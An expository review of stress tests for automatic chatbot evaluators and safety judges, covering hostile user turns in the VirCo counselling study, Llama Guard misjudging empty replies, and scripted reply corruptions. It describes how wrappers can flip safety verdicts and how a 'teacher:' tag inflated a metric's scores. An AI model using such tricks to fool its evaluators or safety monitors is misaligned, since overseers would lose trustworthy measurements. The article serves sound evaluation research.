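# Adversarial dialogue inputs as a stress test for automatic evaluation of chatbot responses

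## How chatbot replies are scored automatically, and what a stress test checks

In automatic evaluation, a program called an evaluator, now usually another language model, scores a chatbot's responses. Developers use the scores to compare versions of a chatbot and to estimate how often one produces something harmful. A stress test adds adversarial material to the conversations being scored: abuse, off-topic questions, garbled text, or replies that someone has altered to look better or safer than they are. If the scores are wrong on this material, any conclusion based on them is in doubt.

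People can also score chatbot replies. In *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (the NSF is the US National Science Foundation), Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) call human rating the most reliable method, but note that it is slow, expensive and not very consistent, because the same annotator may give different scores depending on mood. Few developers can pay people to reread thousands of replies every time they change a model, so they use programs for much of the scoring and have people check those programs.

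### From a conversation to a score

In an invented example, a public library runs a chatbot that helps with loans. A user writes that her book is due tomorrow and asks whether she can keep it longer. The chatbot answers that she can renew it twice. She asks how, and the chatbot replies, "Log in, open My Loans and press Renew next to the title." That last message is the reply to score, and everything before it, from both speakers, is the dialogue context.

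To have a language model score the reply, a developer writes an evaluator prompt. The prompt describes the task (rate how well the final reply fits the conversation), lists criteria such as coherence and correctness, and explains the scale, for example from 1 for a reply that makes no sense in the conversation to 5 for one that fits fully. It also has slots for the dialogue context and the reply. A script fills the slots, sends the prompt to the model and extracts the score from the output, often with a sentence of justification. The library reply would probably get a 5. *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht, 2026) used a prompt with this structure but a three-point scale to evaluate a chatbot that plays a client for trainee counsellors.

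Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here P is the language model, x is the item to evaluate, and C is its context, usually the prompt template and, for a conversation, the earlier messages. The developer chooses how to combine x and C, shown by ⊕. The result, E, may be a score, a choice or a label. The model therefore receives the user's words and the chatbot's words as parts of one text, and only the prompt's wording and layout mark which part it should score.

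### Kinds of evaluator

Older evaluators compare words. BLEU, first used for machine translation, counts the word sequences that a reply shares with a reference response, usually written by a person. This works badly for conversation because a good reply can use different words. "You can do it on our website, under your account" would be a decent answer to the library user, but it shares almost no words with the original. Mehri and colleagues attribute the failure to dialogue being one-to-many, meaning that a given context allows many good replies, and nobody can write them all down in advance.

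Trained metrics are models trained specifically to score dialogue replies. ADEM, an early example, uses the dialogue context, the reply and a reference response to predict a score from 1 to 5. UniEval works without a reference and scores replies by answering yes/no questions about qualities such as coherence.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model given an evaluator prompt, as in the library example. It needs no special training, and the developer can change the criteria by rewriting a paragraph of the prompt.

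A safety judge receives the user's request and the chatbot's reply, and only labels the reply safe or unsafe. Some safety judges are general models with a safety rubric in the prompt, and others are purpose-built classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard. According to *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), their verdicts are used in benchmark scores, in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful output from a chatbot) and in guardrails that screen a chatbot in live use. An error can distort a published benchmark score or let a harmful reply reach a user.

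The evaluators described so far score one reply at a time. A developer can also show an LLM judge two replies to the same context and ask which is better. Gu and colleagues list versions that allow a tie, and one that separates "both good" from "both bad". The "both bad" option helps because a plain comparison between two useless replies still produces a winner. Safety judges mostly label single replies, because the developer wants to know whether a reply is harmful and has little use for knowing that it is less harmful than another.

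### Validation by agreement with people

Developers normally validate an evaluator before relying on it. They collect conversations, have people rate the replies, run the evaluator on the same replies and measure how well the two sets of scores match. For dialogue metrics, the usual measure is a correlation, as Mehri and colleagues describe.

A rank correlation measures whether two sets of scores put the replies in the same order. Kendall's tau, one common version, counts the pairs of replies that people and the evaluator put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Four replies make six pairs, so if the evaluator's order matches the human order except that two neighbouring replies are swapped, five pairs agree and one does not, and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated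 orders give values near 0.

Correlation doesn't show whether an evaluator's scores are too high or too low overall. An evaluator that scores every reply one point below the human rating still correlates perfectly with human ratings. The one-point difference doesn't matter if the developer only wants to know which reply is better, but it does if the developer reports the share of replies that score at least 4.

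Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, whether people or programs. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the raters' actual disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction for chance makes a large difference when nearly all replies are good. Suppose two raters each mark 5 percent of a large set of replies as bad and agree on 92 percent of the set. They disagree on the other 8 percent, but they would have disagreed on only about 9.5 percent if they had assigned their labels at random, so alpha is about 0.16. Social scientists commonly want at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

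Cohen's kappa, a relative of alpha for two raters, is common in work on LLM judges. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a two-step validation. A judge must first correlate strongly with human scores, and then its average kappa with people must lie within one standard deviation of the average kappa among people. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) similarly compares judge–human agreement with the range of human–human agreement, though outside dialogue. This comparison is reasonable because no single set of scores can match everyone's when people disagree.

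Agreement among several language-model judges does not show that their scores are correct, because the models can share scoring habits that people do not have. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) states that "reliability is not validity".

### Why good agreement leaves unusual data open

A validation result is an average over the validation set, so unusual cases barely change it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated replies come from conversations with an abusive user. An evaluator that matches the human label on 95 percent of the other replies and on none of those 20 still matches on 93.1 percent overall, a figure that gives little sign of the failure.

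On ordinary data, good replies tend to have certain surface features, such as sharing words with the conversation. An evaluator that relies on shared words can therefore agree well with people without measuring what they care about. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, point out that developers often use random replies from unrelated conversations as bad examples in training, which encourages this shortcut. If the library chatbot merely repeats the user's question back to her, every word of the reply appears in the conversation, but the reply is worthless. Ordinary validation data may contain no such reply, and then agreement with people on those data doesn't show whether the evaluator would score it correctly.

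The general problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data an evaluator was validated on and the data it is used on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) distinguishes three sources of it in safety testing. Attacks can distort a chatbot's replies. Researchers may validate a judge on one chatbot's replies and then apply it to another's, which read differently. Difficulty also varies by subject, since subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence.

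Agreement with human ratings is still a useful check, because an evaluator that disagrees with people on plain cases is unlikely to judge hard ones well. But Mehri and colleagues say a metric also needs robustness and generalisation. They doubt that correlation with human ratings is a sufficient test even on ordinary data, because the ratings can be unreliable.

### Where adversarial material enters

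One place to put adversarial text is the user's turn. A library user, for example, might insult the chatbot, ask it something absurd or send half a line of nonsense. The evaluator may then give a good reply a lower score because of what the user wrote. Rudolph and colleagues wrote their adversarial turns to imitate faults that could occur in real sessions, so an adversarial turn need not be a hacking attempt.

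Adversarial material can also be in the reply itself. A researcher scrambles the words of a reference response, replaces it with a bare greeting, or adds a wrapper, which is fixed text placed before or after the unchanged reply. The dialogue context is the same for the original and altered versions, so apart from random variation in the evaluator, any difference in score comes from the alteration.

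In the remaining case, someone attacks the chatbot itself, typically with a prompt designed to get around its refusals, and nobody edits the reply. The reply resembles neither a typical refusal nor typical compliance. It may be garbled, hedge heavily, or start to comply and then drift off topic. A safety judge then has to label it.

A researcher who alters an existing reply can compare it with the original, without collecting new human ratings. A reply from a chatbot under attack has no original, so someone has to read and label it by hand. The same is usually true of adversarial user turns, since a new user message calls for a new reply.

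### Should the score stay or fall?

A test also needs an expected result. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which adapts ideas from software testing to language models, distinguishes invariance tests from directional expectation tests. In an invariance test, a change to the input should not change the output, while in a directional expectation test, it should move the output in a known direction. Both kinds compare outputs with each other, so they work on unlabeled data.

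For the library reply, "Sign in, go to My Loans and click Renew beside the book" should score the same as the original, while the same words in random order should score lower. Mehri and colleagues ask for both properties. An evaluator needs both because a program that gave every reply a 4 would pass every invariance test.

People can disagree about which expectation applies. Suppose the library user, instead of asking how to renew, writes, "Forget it. What's the capital of Mongolia?" The chatbot answers, "Ulaanbaatar. Do you still want to renew the book?" If the score should measure how well the chatbot handled the message in front of it, this reply deserves about the same score as the earlier one. A criterion against abrupt changes of topic, read literally, lowers the score even though the user changed the topic. The library might also want a lower score because its chatbot should stick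 to loans. Penalising a chatbot for its user's behaviour seems clearly wrong when the evaluator is prompted to rate the reply. Whether the chatbot should have answered at all depends on what the library wants, so the evaluator can judge that correctly only if the prompt includes the library's wishes.

Altered replies raise the same difficulty. Vasselli and colleagues count a reply as worse than the original if it has a tag such as "agent:" in front, so an evaluator that scores the two equally fails their test. This is fair if the score covers naturalness, but harder to defend if it measures only helpfulness, since the renewal instructions are just as useful with the tag.

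Another test puts a sentence declining to help in front of the same instructions. The reply then contradicts itself, so its quality score should fall, but its safety label should not change because the reply still contains the same information. In *Style Over Substance*, a study of wrappers and safety judges, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) accept that critics may dispute the word "style" when a wrapper adds a new claim, and they report separately on wrappers that change only the tone.

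### Counting the errors

The basic error measures for safety judges come from one table. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each of 1,000 replies to harmful requests has a judge's label and a human label, which is treated as the truth.

| | Judge's label: unsafe | Judge's label: safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human label: unsafe | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Human label: safe | 80 | 720 | 800 |
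| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of unsafe replies that the judge labels safe, which is 20 of 200, or 10 percent. The false positive rate is the share of safe replies that it labels unsafe, which is 80 of 800, also 10 percent. Precision is the share of replies labeled unsafe that are unsafe, which is 180 of 260, or about 69 percent. A judge can therefore label 90 percent of each kind of reply correctly while nearly a third of its "unsafe" labels are wrong, because safe replies outnumber unsafe ones in this set.

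The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the attacked chatbot complied with, according to the judge. With one reply per request, the rate here is 26 percent, compared with 20 percent according to the human labels.

Zhou and colleagues define the flip rate as the share of initially correct verdicts that change when a wrapper is added. Suppose the judge correctly labeled 180 of the 200 unsafe replies. If adding a wrapper that makes harmful text sound harmless switches 27 of those verdicts to "safe", the flip rate is 15 percent. The flip rate excludes the 20 replies the judge had already missed, so every flip is a new error.

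Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input. The noise floor is how often a judge changes its verdict when it scores the same input again. To measure it, Zhou and colleagues score each original reply three times and count the replies that do not get the same verdict every time. They treat a flip rate as meaningful only if its confidence interval lies above the noise floor. If the noise floor is 1 percent, a flip rate of 15 percent over 180 replies is a real effect, but one of 2 percent could easily be chance.

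For evaluators that output scores instead of labels, the evaluator failure rate is the share of cases in which the evaluator does not score the reference response above the altered one. If the reference scores higher in 85 of 100 pairs, ties in 9 and scores lower in 6, the failure rate is 15 percent. Counting ties as failures penalizes LLM judges that output only whole numbers. Some developers avoid most ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. For example, a model that puts 70 percent on a 5 and 30 percent on a 4 yields 4.7. The measure assumes that the altered response is worse, so it suits only tests in which the score should fall.

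Vasselli and colleagues call this measure "attack success rate", since the altered reply is in a sense an attack on the evaluator. That name is better kept for attacks on chatbots, where a high rate suggests a weak chatbot or a judge with many false positives. A high evaluator failure rate is evidence only about the evaluator.

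## Hostile and off-topic user messages: the counselling chatbot study

Trainee counsellors rarely get to work with real clients, so they practise by role-playing with one another. Rudolph and colleagues at a technical university in Nuremberg built VirCo (Virtual Client for Online Counseling), a chatbot that plays the client while the trainee, as the user, writes as the counsellor. In their 2026 study, they gave VirCo rude, off-topic and garbled counsellor messages, then had three people and GPT-4 rate the same replies. GPT-4 rejected far more of the replies than the people did.

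Experts wrote seven personas for VirCo, drawing on documented email counselling and public forum posts. One persona, Elke, suspects that her 16-year-old son Lukas smokes marijuana. Another, Lina, has been off cannabis for a week, but her husband still uses it. Vicuna-13B-1.5, a fairly small open-source language model, generated each reply from the persona, the chat so far and an instruction to answer as that person. The conversations were in German.

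### The test cases and the ratings

Each of the 164 test cases is a conversation history that ends with a new counsellor message, which VirCo has to answer. In 65 cases, the counsellor asks about the client's life. The persona description answers some of these questions, and VirCo must invent plausible answers to the rest. Another 45 cases test whether VirCo keeps track of the conversation. In these, the counsellor repeats a question that the client has already answered or asks a follow-up such as "Can you explain that in more detail?"

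The remaining 54 are adversarial turns, which the researchers call "prompt attacks". They come in six kinds:

- off-topic questions, such as which river is the longest in the world
- unethical advice, such as telling Elke to lock her son in until he tells the truth
- rudeness ("Don't waste my time")
- exceptionally long messages
- messages that ChatGPT rewrote in a formal, poetic or very colloquial style
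- messages with noise added, such as a sensible question about the son's schooling followed by "and true is true" over and over

Only half of these kinds involve a counsellor behaving badly or changing the subject. A long message about formalities is tedious but normal in counselling, and the published example of an unusual style is an ordinary question about how Elke's son blocks her. A single figure for all 54 therefore combines very different disturbances.

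People and GPT-4 rated every reply for coherence and persona consistency on three-point scales where 0 is best. For coherence, 0 means the reply fits the conversation, 1 means it fits but contains grammar or spelling errors, and 2 means it does not fit, is confused or repeats itself. For persona consistency, 0 means the reply is realistic for this client, 1 means the client would probably put it differently, and 2 means the client would definitely not write it.

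The judge was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo from early 2024, prompted to give a rating and a reason. The researchers had noticed that GPT models tend to rate the whole conversation, so they added an instruction to "evaluate only whether the generated message matches the previous conversation". The three human raters had essentially the same instructions and chose between green, yellow and red buttons on a website.

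Converted from percentages into numbers of replies, the coherence ratings were:

| Rater | 0: fits | 1: fits, with language errors | 2: does not fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 114 (69.5%) | 0 | 50 (30.5%) |
| Person 1 | 140 (85.4%) | 20 (12.2%) | 4 (2.4%) |
| Person 2 | 156 (95.1%) | 4 (2.4%) | 4 (2.4%) |
| Person 3 | 145 (88.4%) | 6 (3.7%) | 13 (7.9%) |

The ratings for persona consistency were:

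| Rater | 0: realistic | 1: would put it differently | 2: would not write this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 108 (65.9%) | 16 (9.8%) | 40 (24.4%) |
| Person 1 | 144 (87.8%) | 18 (11.0%) | 2 (1.2%) |
| Person 2 | 148 (90.2%) | 12 (7.3%) | 4 (2.4%) |
| Person 3 | 132 (80.5%) | 18 (11.0%) | 14 (8.5%) |

GPT-4 called 50 replies incoherent, while the human raters called 4, 4 and 13 incoherent.

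### Blaming the client for the counsellor

Rudolph and colleagues read GPT-4's reasons for its worst ratings. More than half of the 50 "incoherent" verdicts, and more than 65 percent of the 40 worst persona verdicts, were on replies to adversarial turns. In most cases the stated reason was something the counsellor had done, such as repeating a question, going off topic, giving unethical advice or being unsympathetic. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 marked the client down for the counsellor's conduct, and even say that the model did not consider VirCo's reply at all.

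The numbers fit the milder version of this claim. If more than half of GPT-4's 50 rejections were on adversarial turns, it rejected at least 26 of the 54 replies to those turns (48 percent) and at most 24 of the other 110 (22 percent). A rate of 22 percent would still be far above the human figures. Some of those 110 cases contain repeated questions, which GPT-4 also complained about, so they are not all ordinary conversations.

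*An AI-Based Virtual Client for Educational Role-Playing* (Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht, 2024) reports an earlier evaluation that used ordinary conversations. Trainees played both sides of 56 counselling chats, and VirCo then generated its own reply to each of the 1,125 counsellor messages. Five people, GPT-3.5 and a slightly older version of GPT-4 rated the replies, with nearly the same prompts.

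GPT-4 rated 9.6 percent of those replies incoherent, while the five people rated between 0 and 4.9 percent incoherent. So even before anyone added an attack, GPT-4 gave that rating about twice as often as most of the people did. In the 2026 study, its rate rose to 30.5 percent, while the human rates stayed low, at 2.4 to 7.9 percent. The rise is unlikely to be chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the new rate, about 24 to 38 percent, is well above 9.6 percent.

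The persona ratings don't allow the same comparison because, in the 2024 results, GPT-4's three percentages for persona consistency match its three for coherence to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. But the GPT-3.5 figures show that a judge can go badly wrong without any attack. GPT-3.5 gave 48 percent of the replies the worst persona rating, largely because it took the persona descriptions too literally. When a counsellor asked Elke whether she agreed to some formalities and she answered "Yes, that's okay", GPT-3.5 objected that such a worried mother would have talked about her worries.

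### How far the diagnosis holds up

The 2026 cases have different histories and questions from those in the other data set, and the researchers also changed the version of GPT-4 and the number of raters. Any of these changes could explain part of the 21-point rise.

The human ratings are also an unreliable reference. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 for coherence and 0.28 for persona consistency, well below the usual minimum of 0.667. The raters mostly agreed on which replies were fine but not on which were bad. No two raters agreed on more than a third of the replies that either had called incoherent.

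Even so, at least 29 of GPT-4's 50 "incoherent" verdicts fell on replies that none of the three people had called incoherent, because together they had called at most 21 different replies incoherent. By the same reasoning, no person agreed with at least 20 of GPT-4's 40 worst persona verdicts.

The coherence scale has no label for a well-spelled reply that fits only partly, because its middle label is for replies that fit but contain language errors. GPT-4, following the written definitions, might have given such replies a 2, while people looking at a yellow button for "fits moderately" might have given them a 1. Counting labels 1 and 2 together removes this difference and narrows the gap, but GPT-4 still faulted 50 replies, while the people faulted 24, 8 and 19.

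A more serious weakness is that the diagnosis relies on GPT-4's own explanations. The prompt asked for the rating first and the reason second, so if GPT-4 followed that format, it had already given the rating before it wrote the explanation. It may have rejected a reply because of some other feature and then explained the rating by citing the most conspicuous thing in the conversation, such as an insult.

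Some of the replies may also have been poor. In one case the counsellor wrote, "If the counseling doesn't help you, then get out of the chat," and VirCo, as the client, answered, "Okay, thanks for the help." All the raters, including GPT-4, found this reply emotionally flat. GPT-4 was criticising the reply itself here, so the claim that it ignored the replies altogether is too strong.

The prompt told GPT-4 to rate only the generated message, but the criteria below that instruction said that "the chat should be coherent" and should not change topic abruptly. A question about rivers breaks those criteria whatever the client answers. The human raters evidently worked out what the researchers wanted, but GPT-4 may have applied the criteria as written, in which case a better prompt would fix part of the problem.

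On balance, the study gives good evidence that GPT-4 judged these replies much too harshly, and suggestive evidence that the counsellor's messages were the cause.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

If an experiment replaces an ordinary counsellor message with a hostile one and VirCo writes a new reply, a drop in the judge's rating may be correct, because the new reply may be worse.

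In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a user's behaviour changes a chatbot's replies. They had a language model play teenagers in conversations with 18 chatbots. When a chatbot refused a request or set a limit, they copied the conversation up to that point, then had the teenager accept the limit in one copy and use emotional pressure in another. After the pressure, the chatbots' failure rate rose by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse, 11.8 on giving mental-health diagnoses and 9.7 on medication advice.

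An LLM judge scored the conversations, so the rise could come from the judge marking the chatbot down for the teenager's behaviour. This bias probably explains little of the rise, because the criteria concern specific acts, such as giving a diagnosis, which are easy to locate in the chatbot's own messages. Difficult users therefore probably get worse replies.

Keeping the old reply avoids this problem, but the reply may make no sense after a different message. Rudeness can be added without changing the question, so that the old reply still fits. For example, Elke's reply "His grades have dropped and he won't talk to me about it" answers both "How is your son doing at school?" and "How is your son doing at school? Hurry up, I haven't got all day." Some people may still find it less realistic that Elke ignores the rudeness, so people need to rate the reply in both versions.

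No single reply suits both an off-topic question and an ordinary one, so a researcher would have to write a good reply to each and check with human raters that the two are about equally good. For the question about rivers, the reply could be "The Nile, I think, but what does that have to do with Lukas?"

Let J be the share of good replies that the judge calls incoherent, and H the share that people call incoherent. The judge's bias is then

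bias = (J after hostile turns − J after ordinary turns) − (H after hostile turns − H after ordinary turns).

If the judge's share rises from 10 to 35 percent and the human share rises from 4 to 7 percent, the bias is 25 − 3, or 22 percentage points. Subtracting the human increase removes the effect of any loss of quality that people also see.

Adding a deliberately bad reply to each hostile message would test the stronger claim that the judge's ratings don't depend on the reply. If they don't, good and bad replies to the same insult will get about the same ratings. If the insult lowers both ratings but the good reply still scores higher, the ratings reflect the reply's quality as well as a penalty for the insult.

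The experiment would need only about 45 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if the hostile version turned 22 percent of the judge's verdicts from coherent to incoherent and 2 percent the other way. Testing the six kinds of adversarial turn separately would take around 270 pairs. The experiment would also be worth repeating with the rating and the reason in the opposite order, and with the criterion about topic changes applied explicitly to the client alone. A developer could instead show the judge only the current reply, but then the judge couldn't assess whether the reply fits the conversation.

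### Harmful requests and harmless replies

Safety judges can make a similar mistake, labelling a reply unsafe because the user asked for something harmful. Burnat and Davidson (2026) came across an unusually clear case in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, while studying whether chatbots behave differently when a request looks like a test. They used Meta's Llama Guard 3 to rescore 5,040 replies, some of which were empty. Llama Guard labelled 45 percent of the empty replies unsafe, although its prompt asked it to assess only the chatbot's last message. An empty reply contains nothing harmful, so the verdicts were almost certainly based on the request. Because the empty replies were all identical in quality, this is close to the experiment that the VirCo study lacks.

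Burnat and Davidson also found that Llama Guard flagged refusals that named the harmful topic, such as one declining to help make a firearm untraceable. This is a different error because the alarming words are in the reply itself. They used only 20 test items, so the exact rates may not carry over to other data. But empty replies were common. They made up about half of one chatbot's output on the harmful-leaning items, and the researchers had to set all empty replies to "safe" by hand.

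A judge that mistakes a harmful request for a harmful reply makes more errors when chatbots often give harmless replies to harmful requests. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 replies from seven open-weight chatbots. About half of the requests were labelled "malicious", but only 3.7 percent of the replies were harmful. The request and reply labels matched in 50.5 percent of cases, so a judge that copied the request label would be wrong about half the time.

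That figure needs some care because, for two of the four sources of requests, "malicious" meant an attempt to override the chatbot's instructions, which may not involve anything dangerous. An LLM judge also labelled the replies, though on a sample of 1,050 it agreed with each of two human annotators at least as well as they agreed with each other.

Mishra and colleagues then tested classifiers with and without the reply. For the off-the-shelf Llama Guard 3, the reply helped less than one would hope:

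| Llama Guard 3 | Precision | Share of harmful replies found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off the shelf, request only | 5% | 73% |
| Off the shelf, request and reply | 17% | 45% |
| After further training, request only | 7% | 85% |
| After further training, request and reply | 75% | 88% |

Before further training, about five in six of the "unsafe" labels from Meta's classifier were wrong even when it could see the chatbot's reply, partly because Meta trained it with a different definition of unsafe. After further training on labelled replies, its precision reached 75 percent, but dropped to 7 percent when the researchers withheld the reply. The retrained classifier therefore got nearly all of its useful information from the chatbot's words. This is the most encouraging result on the problem because it shows that a classifier can learn to judge the chatbot rather than the user.

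Developers who use a general model as the judge tend to rely on instructions instead. The safety-judge prompt in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) puts the request and the reply in separate tags and tells the judge to consider only what the reply supplies, "not the harmful intent expressed in the user request". This instruction is more explicit than the one in the VirCo prompt, and no other criterion conflicts with it. The researchers also checked the judge against 624 labelled examples, a sensible precaution since Llama Guard had a clear instruction too.

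### Can newer judges find the faulty turn?

In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 models current in May 2026 could locate a flaw in a conversation. Each test item is a pair of conversations about the same document, such as a research paper or a company's annual report. One conversation contains a single flaw in one of the chatbot's turns. The chatbot might contradict itself, invent an answer or forget an earlier instruction. The model being tested has to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and gets credit only if all three are right.

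The researchers rated judges and items together on the Elo scale used in chess. A judge's chance of success, meaning that it traces a fault to a particular turn, is 1/(1 + 10^((item − judge)/400)), where "item" and "judge" are the two ratings. In mid-2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 1,959, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest, 762. On an item of middling difficulty, rated 1,100, these ratings imply success rates of about 99 and 12 percent.

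RankJudge doesn't show whether judges would blame the right speaker. All the flaws are in the chatbot's messages, and each numbered turn contains both a user message and the reply, so the judge never has to choose between the speakers. The simulated users can be sceptical, misinformed or scattered, but none is abusive. The type of user made little difference to how hard an item was, but this doesn't rule out judges penalising a chatbot for its user. Both conversations in a pair have the same type of user, so a judge that did this would penalise both and could still pick the right one.

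A developer can use that cancellation to compare two versions of VirCo. If the judge sees both replies to the same insult, any penalty for the insult should largely cancel out. Comparison seems to help human raters too. In another part of the VirCo study, Rudolph and colleagues had three raters sort replies from eight model versions side by side, and alpha rose to 0.60. However, the developer can't learn from a comparison what share of the replies is acceptable.

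Tang and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that better instructions will always be enough. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked only eleventh, so they studied its mistakes and wrote four new prompts to correct them, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and another with explicit decision rules. None made it as accurate as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was with the original prompt. They conclude that developers would do better to switch judges than to keep rewriting the prompt, but one model is weak evidence for such a general claim. In the VirCo study the prompt had an identifiable fault, so rewriting it would still be worth trying first.

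### Judges and clinicians

Other researchers have compared LLM judges with clinicians on mental-health conversations, mostly ones in which a chatbot is meant to help a distressed user. The best documented case is VERA-MH, a benchmark for how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that an early version of the benchmark's judge matched individual clinicians on 41 to 60 percent of ratings, depending on the aspect rated, and that the clinicians agreed with one another even less often. The judge was more lenient than the clinicians and never used the rating "actively damaging", which they chose 7 percent of the time.

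Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) got much better results in a later test, reported in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They trained six clinicians to use a detailed 30-item form, had three of them rate each of 90 simulated conversations, and gave four LLM judges the same form. Alpha between each judge and the clinicians' consensus was 0.77 to 0.82, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians. A consensus is steadier than any one person's ratings, so this doesn't mean the judges were better than clinicians.

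One of the four judges, GPT-4o, reached 0.81 although it is only a few months newer than the model in the VirCo study. The age of VirCo's judge therefore probably does not fully explain its failure. A detailed form and the absence of hostile users may matter as much. Even so, the four judges detected only 77 to 85 percent of the behaviour that the consensus put in the most harmful category.

Two other comparisons found moderate to good agreement. The judge in *TherapyGym* (2026) rated ten-turn therapy dialogues on 11 skills, and *What Users Cannot See* (2026) used two LLM judges to assess emotional-support replies. The table uses different statistics for different studies, so its values can be compared only within a row.

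| Study | Judge with experts | Experts with one another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *VERA-MH Concept Paper* | 41–60% identical ratings | 36–48% identical ratings |
| Bentley and colleagues | alpha 0.77–0.82 | alpha 0.77 |
| *TherapyGym* | average rank correlation 0.56 | reliability 0.59, from a 1986 study of the same scale |
| *What Users Cannot See* | kappa 0.63–0.72 | kappa 0.40–0.80 |

Mock and colleagues tested the most recent judges in this group for the teenage conversations. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched their majority verdict in 91 percent of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 89 percent. But most of those verdicts concerned only whether a safety criterion applied to the conversation. On the 58 verdicts about how well the chatbot had responded, alpha for Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 0.66. The teenagers who push back are a milder version of VirCo's hostile counsellors,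 but 58 verdicts are too few to show whether the judge does worse after pushback.

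## Corrupted and irrelevant replies: scripted tests of dialogue evaluators

The VirCo study changed the user's messages, which may also have made the chatbot's replies worse. A scripted test keeps the conversation unchanged and uses a program to damage the reply by fixed rules, such as reversing the words or substituting a stock phrase. The researchers then check whether the score falls.

Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, ran such tests on ADEM, the trained metric that scores replies from 1 to 5. They used Twitter conversations with replies that people had rated highly. When they reversed the word order of a reply, ADEM scored it higher than the original in 48.66 percent of cases. When they used "fantastic! how are you?" as the reply to every conversation, ADEM scored it above the reference response in 86.93 percent of cases.

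ADEM's scores barely separated good replies from bad. The reference responses averaged 2.75 with a standard deviation of 0.34, and nearly all the altered versions averaged between 2.65 and 2.85. A metric with such a narrow range of scores can still correlate with human ratings, because correlation does not depend on how widely the scores are spread.

A reply can also be fluent but irrelevant to the conversation. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the DailyDialog++ data set. For each of 11,429 conversations, people wrote five irrelevant replies that reused words from the conversation. In one conversation, a speaker boasts that push-ups are a piece of cake, and an irrelevant reply is "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?"

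The researchers also built a trained metric, DEB, from the language model BERT and a very large collection of Reddit exchanges. DEB could tell relevant replies from randomly chosen ones with 88 percent accuracy, but its accuracy on the hand-written irrelevant replies was only 67 percent, where guessing would give 50. Training on both kinds of bad reply raised its accuracy on the hand-written ones to 93 percent. Training another metric, RUBER-Large, on the hand-written kind alone raised its accuracy on those replies from 69 to 90 percent but lowered its accuracy on random replies from 82 to 64 percent.

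LLM judges need no such training, and *Emphasising Structured Information* (2024) found that they did better overall than older metrics on irrelevant replies that share words with the conversation. But they often failed the tests in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023). To pass, a judge had to score the damaged reply lower than the original by more than a set margin, usually 0.2. When a random reply replaced the real one, the margin was 0.3, and Google's PaLM 2 passed in 62.3 percent of cases and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in 39.1 percent. When the damage was repetition within the reply, no model passed in more than 13.9 percent. ChatGPT may have scored many of the other random replies lower than the real ones, but by too little to pass. The tests did not include GPT-4.

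ChatGPT's ratings of single replies correlated slightly better with human ratings than PaLM 2's did (0.48 against 0.45), but ChatGPT detected only 23 percent of the damage to single replies, compared with 40 percent for PaLM 2. Choosing between them by correlation would therefore have favored the model that missed more of the damage.

### Twenty ways to spoil a reply

Vasselli and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark to compare correlation and robustness directly. One reason was a 2023 contest for chatbots that write teachers' replies, in which contestants found that putting "teacher:" in front of a reply raised its score from DialogRPT, a metric trained on Reddit data.

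The benchmark uses 100 conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of short everyday exchanges, and 60 from Topical-Chat, a collection of longer conversations in which speakers use facts they were given. Reference responses average 7.8 tokens (words or pieces of words) in DailyDialog and 22.9 in Topical-Chat. People had already rated several replies to each conversation, so the researchers could measure both correlation with those ratings and robustness on the same conversations.

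One DailyDialog conversation ends with the question "What did you want to drink?", and the reference response is "I was thinking about getting a soda." A script turns each reference response into altered replies of four families:

| Family | Versions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker tag | 3 | agent: I was thinking about getting a soda. |
| Static phrase | 7 | I don't know, what do you think? |
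| Broken grammar | 7 | a I soda was about thinking getting . |
| Repeated context | 2 (3 in Topical-Chat) | What did you want to drink? |

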